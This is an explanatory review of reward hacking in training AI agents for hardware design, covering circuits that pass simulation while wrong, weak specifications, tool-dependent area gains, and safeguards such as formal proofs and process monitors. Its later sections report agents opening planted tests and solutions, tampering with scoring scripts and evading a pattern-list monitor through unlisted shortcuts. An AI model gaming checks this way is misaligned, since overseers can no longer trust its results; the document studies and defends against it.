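Quick estimates of quality are riskier than quick correctness checks, because they can discard the best design. Hsin and colleagues scored working circuits by area multiplied by running time, using open-source tools that ran over 30 times faster than commercial ones, but the score left out power. For a circuit that assigns workers to jobs, the optimised version was 1% smaller at a 3-nanosecond clock but used 28% more power, so it was worse overall. At 4 nanoseconds, it was smaller and used less power. For their best result,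 a Huffman coder, they claim a 66% reduction in the product of power, time and area. In their figures, the product fell from 25.6 million to 15.4 million, which is a 40% reduction; the old product was 66% larger than the new one.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delta*, measured how often such shortcuts choose the wrong circuit. They had coding agents write 330 working variants of 43 designs and ran a full commercial synthesis on each variant. Synthesis took a median of 51 minutes for large designs and 6.4 hours for the largest. The aim was to find the smallest variant that met its timing target.

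| Method | Right choice, all 43 designs | Right choice, 12 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 reading the code | 63% | 50% |
| Open-source synthesis | 58% | 17% |
| Commercial synthesis at medium effort | 77% | 50% |
| Stopping the worse half at fixed stages | 98% | 92% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% |

The variants often differed by only a few percent, which is less than the error of the faster methods. Partial results from the full synthesis can also mislead, because the tool's area estimate may start at up to 2.8 times the final value and then shrink by different amounts for different designs.

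Cai and colleagues correct for this using the finished synthesis of the original design. Suppose the original's area was 200 at some stage and 100 at the end, and a new variant's area is 240 at the same stage. The new variant should end near 120. The program multiplies this by a safety factor based on other designs, say 0.95, to get a lower limit of 114. If a finished variant that meets timing has an area below this limit by more than a small margin, say 105, the program stops the new variant's run.

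This reduced the total work by 45% without losing any of the best designs. Almost all of the saving came from large circuits. On small ones, the extra bookkeeping sometimes took more time than it saved. So far, the method works only for area. A variant's timing isn't certain until synthesis finishes, so the program can't tell from a partial run whether a variant with a small area will be fast enough.

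## How can an agent score well without a correct design, and what prevents it?

Most known ways to score well without a correct design start with a mistake in the scoring. A test may miss a requirement, a specification may require too little, an area figure may hold for only one synthesis tool, or the scoring program may record the wrong verdict. An agent can also skip the design work, for example by finding the reference solution. No single safeguard covers all of these. In hardware, the safeguard with the strongest evidence is running formal checks on designs that have already passed simulation.

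The right remedy depends on whether the agent scored well through the design it wrote or by accessing the tests. Suppose a model writes thousands of modules and the testbench never checks the overflow flag. Some modules will leave the flag out, and a reward for small area will make that omission more common, without any attempt to cheat. The formal definition of reward hacking covers this case because it is based on comparing scores, regardless of intent. An agent games the check deliberately if it opens the hidden tests or edits the script that runs them. Adding a test for the overflow flag removes the advantage of omitting it, but does little against an agent that can read or edit the tests.

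### Wrong circuits that pass simulation

Leaving something out of a circuit usually makes it smaller, so some of the designs with the best area figures will be small because they are wrong. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *SiliconGym*, a training environment for hardware agents that holds the tasks, runs the tools and returns the rewards. Of 508 generated designs that had passed simulation and had valid PPA figures, 54 appeared to reduce the area by more than 5%. Stricter checks rejected 31 of those 54.

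| Result of the stricter checks | Designs |
|---|---|
| A formal tool found inputs that give a different output | 24 |
| The design relies on an invalid starting state | 5 |
| The ports differ from the reference's | 2 |
| Equivalent to the reference for 20 steps | 14 |
| Equivalent to the reference for all inputs | 8 |
| The proof ran out of time | 1 |

Therefore, 57% of the apparent savings were invalid. Zhang and colleagues don't report the same checks for the other 454 designs. The error rate among those is probably lower, because missing logic tends to put a faulty design in the group with large savings.

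One rejected design was for a circuit called audio. The reference uses 33-bit counters and takes its output from selected bits, while the generated version uses narrower counters, equality tests and control flags. Every counter bit needs a register and logic to increment it, so narrowing the counters greatly reduces the area of a small module, and the area fell by 34.9%. The new version passed simulation, but it counts and resets differently from the reference, and the formal tool found a sequence of inputs for which the two circuits' outputs differ at step 19.

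ChipSeek's formula divides the reference's area by the new design's, so this circuit would score 1 ÷ 0.651 ≈ 1.54 for area, while a faithful copy of the reference would score 1. As long as the testbench accepts the broken circuit, training favours it over a correct one.

A second rejected design, sixtycounter, narrowed a 28-bit counter to 21 bits and added a line that sets its starting value, which reduced the area by 10.9%. A simulator applies such a line, but registers in a manufactured chip generally power up with unpredictable values and hold them until a reset. The simulation therefore started the circuit in a state that the chip might never be in.

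Simulating the synthesised gates can expose errors that simulating the RTL misses. *CktFormalizer* (2026) reports on an agent that wrote SystemVerilog for VerilogEval's problems. Of its designs that passed RTL simulation, 3.4% failed simulation after synthesis and 6.1% failed it after placement and routing. These rates are far below 57%, but these designs were not selected for large area savings.

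### Specifications that ask for too little

A formal proof covers every input, but it proves only what the specification requires. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, ran into this problem when training a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, which has a built-in verifier. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only built, and 0 if it did neither or if it changed the specification or switched verification off. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% before training to a peak of 58.1%, and ended at 53.9%.

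Some of this progress came from tasks that a program could pass without the model working out a solution. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 verifies. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, but its specification contained a helper function that calculates that area, so the model only had to call it. Neither program tampered with anything, so there were no grounds for the anti-cheating checks to reject them.

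It isn't clear how much of the 53.9% came from such tasks. Allowing for the partial credit, between 48.8% and 53.9% of the programs verified. Tan looked for exploits in the outputs for five held-out tasks, which showed how the model earned its reward but not how often it used exploits to do so.

To clean up the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, how well its specification matched the intended problem, and how much of the solution it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. It removed the largest share from the collection used in the first run, keeping 196 of 677. Training on the filtered tasks ended with a held-out reward of 9.7%.

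The drop from 53.9% to 9.7% doesn't measure how much of the first result was fake, because the filter also removed easy tasks and brought in tasks from other sources, and the model had to answer in a different format. Tan describes the 9.7% as a verified pass rate, but it may not be one, because the reward still appears to have included 0.1 for building. If so, a model whose programs nearly all build but never verify could have scored 9.7%.

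Removing the tasks with shortcut solutions made passes more meaningful but also rarer, and the reward became harder to learn from. On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward reached 24.7% at step 120 but had fallen to 9.7% by step 150, and the training reward fell with it. Tan attributes much of the difficulty to groups in which every rollout gets the same result.

In a later run, a model with 30 billion parameters passed verification on 31.1% of the filtered held-out tasks. It could see the verifier's errors and had up to four attempts. Because the model, the reward and the number of attempts all changed, the run doesn't show which change helped. Repair seems to have contributed little, since 87 of the 90 successes in the held-out logs came on the first attempt.

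The problem can get worse when a model writes its own specification. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that an empty specification, such as `ensures true`, always verifies and can therefore outscore a meaningful one that the verifier fails to prove. SpecRL gives a reward of 0 to such specifications and to answers that add assumptions or change the program. A rule against `ensures true` would not have caught the specification in the cowbell task, because "the result is not negative" is a real requirement, though far too weak. Hardware agents that write assertions could likewise score well by writing conditions that almost any circuit meets.

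### Savings that disappear in another tool

Even a correct design can get an undeserved PPA score, because the figures describe the circuit that one synthesis tool made from the code. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ChipSeek's reward with open-source tools, then examined 178 of its answers, for 33 designs, that had a lower product of power, area and delay than their references. Most of the gains disappeared when they synthesised the same code with Genus, a commercial tool.

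| Result with commercial synthesis | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still better than the reference | 34 | 19% |
| Within 0.1% of the reference | 98 | 55% |
| Worse than the reference | 46 | 26% |

Ties are common because a strong synthesis tool often makes the improvement itself. In one answer, the model replaced a compact expression with explicit comparisons of pairs of values. Yosys, the open-source tool, built the reference from 20 gates and the answer from 10, and the product of power, area and delay fell to a quarter. Genus built both from the same 10 gates, and so did Yosys after Zhang and colleagues changed one of its options. The model had therefore earned its reward by compensating for a Yosys setting.

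Some designs that scored well with the open-source tools used for the training reward were worse than the reference under Genus. For an 8-bit multiplier, the model replaced a shift-and-add circuit with Verilog's multiplication operator. The product fell to 26% of the reference's with the open-source tools but rose to 102% with Genus, because the new circuit used 8.5% more power. The training reward also greatly understated the quality of a divider that used Verilog's division operator. Its product was 93% of the reference's under open-source synthesis and 30% under Genus.

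*CktEvo* (2026) found a similar pattern with another commercial tool, Synopsys Design Compiler. Improvements were smaller than with open-source synthesis, mainly because the commercial tool often reduced the original code and the rewrite to the same netlist.

Correctness results carry over between tools much better than PPA results. On VerilogEval, switching from the open-source simulator Icarus to the commercial Xcelium changed each trained model's success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. The simulators still disagreed on some individual tasks. On one task, Xcelium accepted all 20 answers from one model and Icarus rejected them all, because the simulators differed in their support for the `break` statement.

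It is harder to tell whether a team should train with commercial synthesis. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model with commercial tools and compared both models with the untrained one on 24 designs. Training with commercial tools improved the average product under Genus by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for training with open-source tools. But all three models had identical results under Genus on 20 of the designs, so the entire difference comes from the other four. They also ran each kind of training only once.

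### Verdicts that have nothing to do with the design

A score sometimes reflects what happened to the computer that ran the test. Zhang and colleagues found a generated 23-line design whose evaluation pushed memory use to 16.4 GiB. When they tested four identical copies at once in shared memory, the system ran out of memory and killed some processes, and the copies scored 1, 0, 1 and 1.

In GRPO, the copy that scored 0 would get an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. These updates would cancel if the four responses were identical, but the designs in an ordinary group differ, so the update would favour those that happened to run while memory was free.

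A fixed memory limit for each evaluation made the scores repeatable in all six of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, but the limit then becomes part of the task. The 23-line design passed with enough memory and scored 0 under a tight limit, whether or not an engineer would have minded the memory use.

A scoring program can also pass a design whose test never finished. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *iCoder-27B*, had a coding agent run most of the development of a model for RTL and graphics-processor code. During training, the agent found that some testbenches stopped before finishing their checks. The scoring program passed any design that produced no failure message, so these designs earned the full reward. Under the new rule, only an explicit pass message earns the reward. This works only if the design under test can't print that message itself.

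The same project also had tests that failed before they reached the design, because an input file was missing or the simulator was the wrong version. Scoring these as 0 would teach the model that its designs were bad when nobody had tested them. Yang, Lyu and colleagues retry such a run and, if there is still no verdict, exclude it from both the group's mean and standard deviation and the update. If they applied this rule to the four identical copies, the killed one would drop out and the other three would have equal rewards, so the group would correctly produce no update.

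Excusing failures creates another risk, because an incorrect design that crashes the simulator might avoid a penalty. Yang, Lyu and colleagues reduce this risk by excusing only faults on a fixed list and attributing all other failures to the design.

Small programming errors can have the same effect as a badly chosen reward. When Zhang and colleagues rescored 256 answers from ChipSeek's training, they found that one had lost its PPA bonus because the bonus was a whole number and the original program accepted only decimals. In the iCoder project, a limit on prompt length removed over two thirds of one benchmark's validation tasks without warning, so the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest prompts.

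### Shortcuts around the work

The clearest evidence of agents gaming their checks comes from software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, distinguishes weak tests that accept wrong answers from agents that exploit leaked information, for example by looking up the published fix for a bug. The Qwen team logged each agent's commands, file accesses and network use during training, and penalised rollouts that matched a list of suspicious patterns. They compared agents trained with and without this monitoring on three versions of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench.

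| Average over the three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor had better test results, but it solved far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut. The table probably overstates the monitor's benefit, because the same list of patterns was used both to penalise shortcuts in training and to count them afterwards. If an agent switched to an unlisted shortcut, its solutions would be counted in the top row. The Qwen team tried to limit this by having another agent review new rollouts and add to the list during training.

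Removing known leaks in advance helped but was not enough. In an environment that the Qwen team had already hardened, rollouts that tampered with the scoring scripts passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Rollouts that retrieved solution material passed 72% of the time. These are correlations, and an agent may be more likely to tamper when stuck on a hard task.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) measured this kind of behaviour more directly in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. For each of 89 terminal tasks, they placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could open, with a note explaining what the files were. A program recorded every access. With no warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against exploiting vulnerabilities lowered this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests lowered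 it to zero.

Instructions work better on some models than on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of tasks with no warning, in 59.8% with the general warning, and still in 16.3% after an explicit instruction not to read that folder.

For GPT-5.6 Sol at least, the environment alone does not explain the access, because the files stayed the same and only the instructions changed. But opening a file is not always an attempt to deceive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The recorded rates cover only the planted files, so they are a lower bound on the rate of all shortcuts.

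Rates on other benchmarks vary widely. Roth and colleagues tested four of the models on tasks whose tests contradict the specification, and the models exploited 78% to 100% of them. On another benchmark for reward hacking, the same models hacked the reward in at most 2% of cases. A rate measured on one kind of opportunity is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and none of these experiments used chip-design tools. The SiliconGym audit doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it examined finished designs and can't show whether a model changed the audio counters by mistake or because training had rewarded similar changes.

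### What each safeguard catches, misses and costs

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness gates before quality scores | Small or fast circuits that fail a check | Errors that every gate accepts | Little or no signal when every design fails |
| Negative controls | Checks that accept known bad answers | Mistakes unlike the controls | Wrong answers made for each task |
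| Hidden tests | Designs fitted to the visible tests | Requirements missing from both sets | A second set of tests that can't serve as feedback |
| Bounded proof | Any mismatch within the set number of cycles | Mismatches that appear later | A trusted reference and more computing time |
| Complete proof | Any mismatch with the reference | Mistakes in the reference itself | May never finish on a large design |
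| Second tool chain | Gains and verdicts tied to one tool | Errors that both tools share | Licences and running time |
| Task audit | Vague, leaky or mismatched tasks | Subtle mismatches | Fewer tasks and rarer passes |
| Review of the agent's process | Looked-up answers and edited tests | Unlisted shortcuts and honest design errors | Full logs and a reviewer |

**Gates.** A gate is only as good as the checks behind it. ChipSeek already required a design to pass its tests before it could earn anything for area, and the audio circuit would have cleared that gate. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER-Bench*, propose a much longer series of gates. The score is

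G × exp(−Σ wⱼ × max(0, log(mⱼ ÷ target for mⱼ)))

where each mⱼ is a measurement such as area or delay and wⱼ is its weight. G is 1 if the design passes simulation, an equivalence check, gate-level simulation, timing analysis, routing and two layout checks, and 0 if it fails any of them. A valid design that exceeds its area target by 20%, with a weight of 0.5, and meets the others scores about 0.91. An invalid one scores 0 however small it is. Zhou and colleagues also check for signal paths without a timing constraint, since a design could otherwise seem to meet its timing target because the tool never checked the slow path.

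Using seven gates brings back the sparse reward that dense feedback was supposed to fix, because a model that is still learning will produce many groups in which every design scores 0. Running the full series is also slow for training. On a 96-core computer, taking a small processor from RTL to a layout took 18.3 minutes, compared with seconds for a simulation. These gates are better suited to computing a final score or checking a shortlist of designs than to scoring every rollout.

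A **negative control** checks the scoring program by submitting an answer that should fail. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) describes three quick controls for its hardware tasks. The reference solution must pass, while an empty submission and a copy of the supplied netlist must fail. These controls catch a scoring program that accepts everything, but not one that accepts an almost correct circuit. To catch that error, the controls must include faulty designs that resemble real mistakes.

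CLOSER-Bench uses this principle to score agents that write testbenches. The score is the number of hidden faults in a bus converter, out of 17, that the testbench catches, or 0 if the testbench rejects the correct design. This is the reward suggested earlier as an alternative to coverage. Codex with GPT-5.6 caught all 17 faults, a second agent caught one, and a third scored 0 for rejecting the correct design. All three had repaired faults in the same converter in both of their attempts, so the repair task alone would not have distinguished them. But each agent wrote only one testbench.

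Few training tasks have such controls. SiliconGym tests whether a task runs, accepts its reference answer, rejects known bad answers (the negative controls), prevents the agent from accessing the hidden tests and shows the agent the right files. Of its 3,470 tasks, 3,133 RTL-writing tasks pass four of these five checks, but Zhang and colleagues report only 24 tasks that pass all five. Any change to a task or its tools requires repeating the checks.

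**Hidden tests.** Yu and colleagues propose scoring designs with checks that the agent never saw. This works best if the hidden tests differ in kind from the visible ones. Zhou and colleagues, for example, vary the bus width, transfer length and operating conditions instead of only drawing new random inputs. Hidden tests lose their value if the agent can query them repeatedly, as in Trace2Skill.

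Only eight of the 23 designs that survived the SiliconGym audit had complete proofs, and all eight were circuits without clocked state. Another 14 had bounded proofs, which showed only that they matched their references for 20 steps. The audio circuit's error appeared at step 19, so a proof limited to 15 steps would have missed it. Some of the 14 may contain errors that appear after those 20 steps, but checking further would take more computing time.

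Zhang and colleagues recommend training with open-source tools and auditing saved designs with commercial ones. Commercial synthesis is too slow for most teams to run on every rollout. In *PRISM* (2026), a system that optimises RTL, commercial synthesis and reading its reports took 50% of the total running time, while the open-source synthesis step took 8%. Auditing would prevent a team from reporting gains that don't exist, but the model would still have been trained to make rewrites that the commercial tool Genus makes unnecessary. Average scores barely differed between simulators, so there it is probably enough to keep the version constant and investigate the tasks on which two simulators disagree.

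**Task audits.** Auditing tasks may also reduce the need for partial credit. The Qwen team found that tasks no rollout had solved were much more likely to be flawed. Some of the groups in which every rollout fails may therefore come from tasks with vague instructions, or with tests that check something other than what the instructions ask for. Removing such a task would be better than giving partial credit on it, which would teach the model to satisfy a faulty test.

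Language models that audit tasks also make mistakes. The Qwen team had one inspect each task and compared its judgements with human ones using the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The best version of this auditor scored 91% on whether the instructions were clear, but 81% on whether the tests matched them. T1's audit relied on a language model too. In RTL, judging whether the tests match the instructions includes noticing that a testbench never raises both requests at once, which requires knowing what the circuit should do as well as reading the test.

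A reviewer who examines the agent's process can reject a design that passes every proof if the agent copied the reference solution. The same reviewer would probably have approved the audio circuit, since writing a narrower counter is a normal design choice. Process review and formal checks therefore catch almost entirely different failures, and both are needed.

A strict rule about how an agent produces its answer can also reject valid work. In the graphics-processor half of the iCoder project, some answers earned the reward by wrapping a call to an existing library in a trivial amount of new code. Yang, Lyu and colleagues gave all such answers a reward of 0, then found that the rule was rejecting valid solutions to a different benchmark, which allows library calls. They kept the rule only for tasks that forbid such calls. A hardware team would also have to decide whether an agent may reuse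 modules already in the repository.
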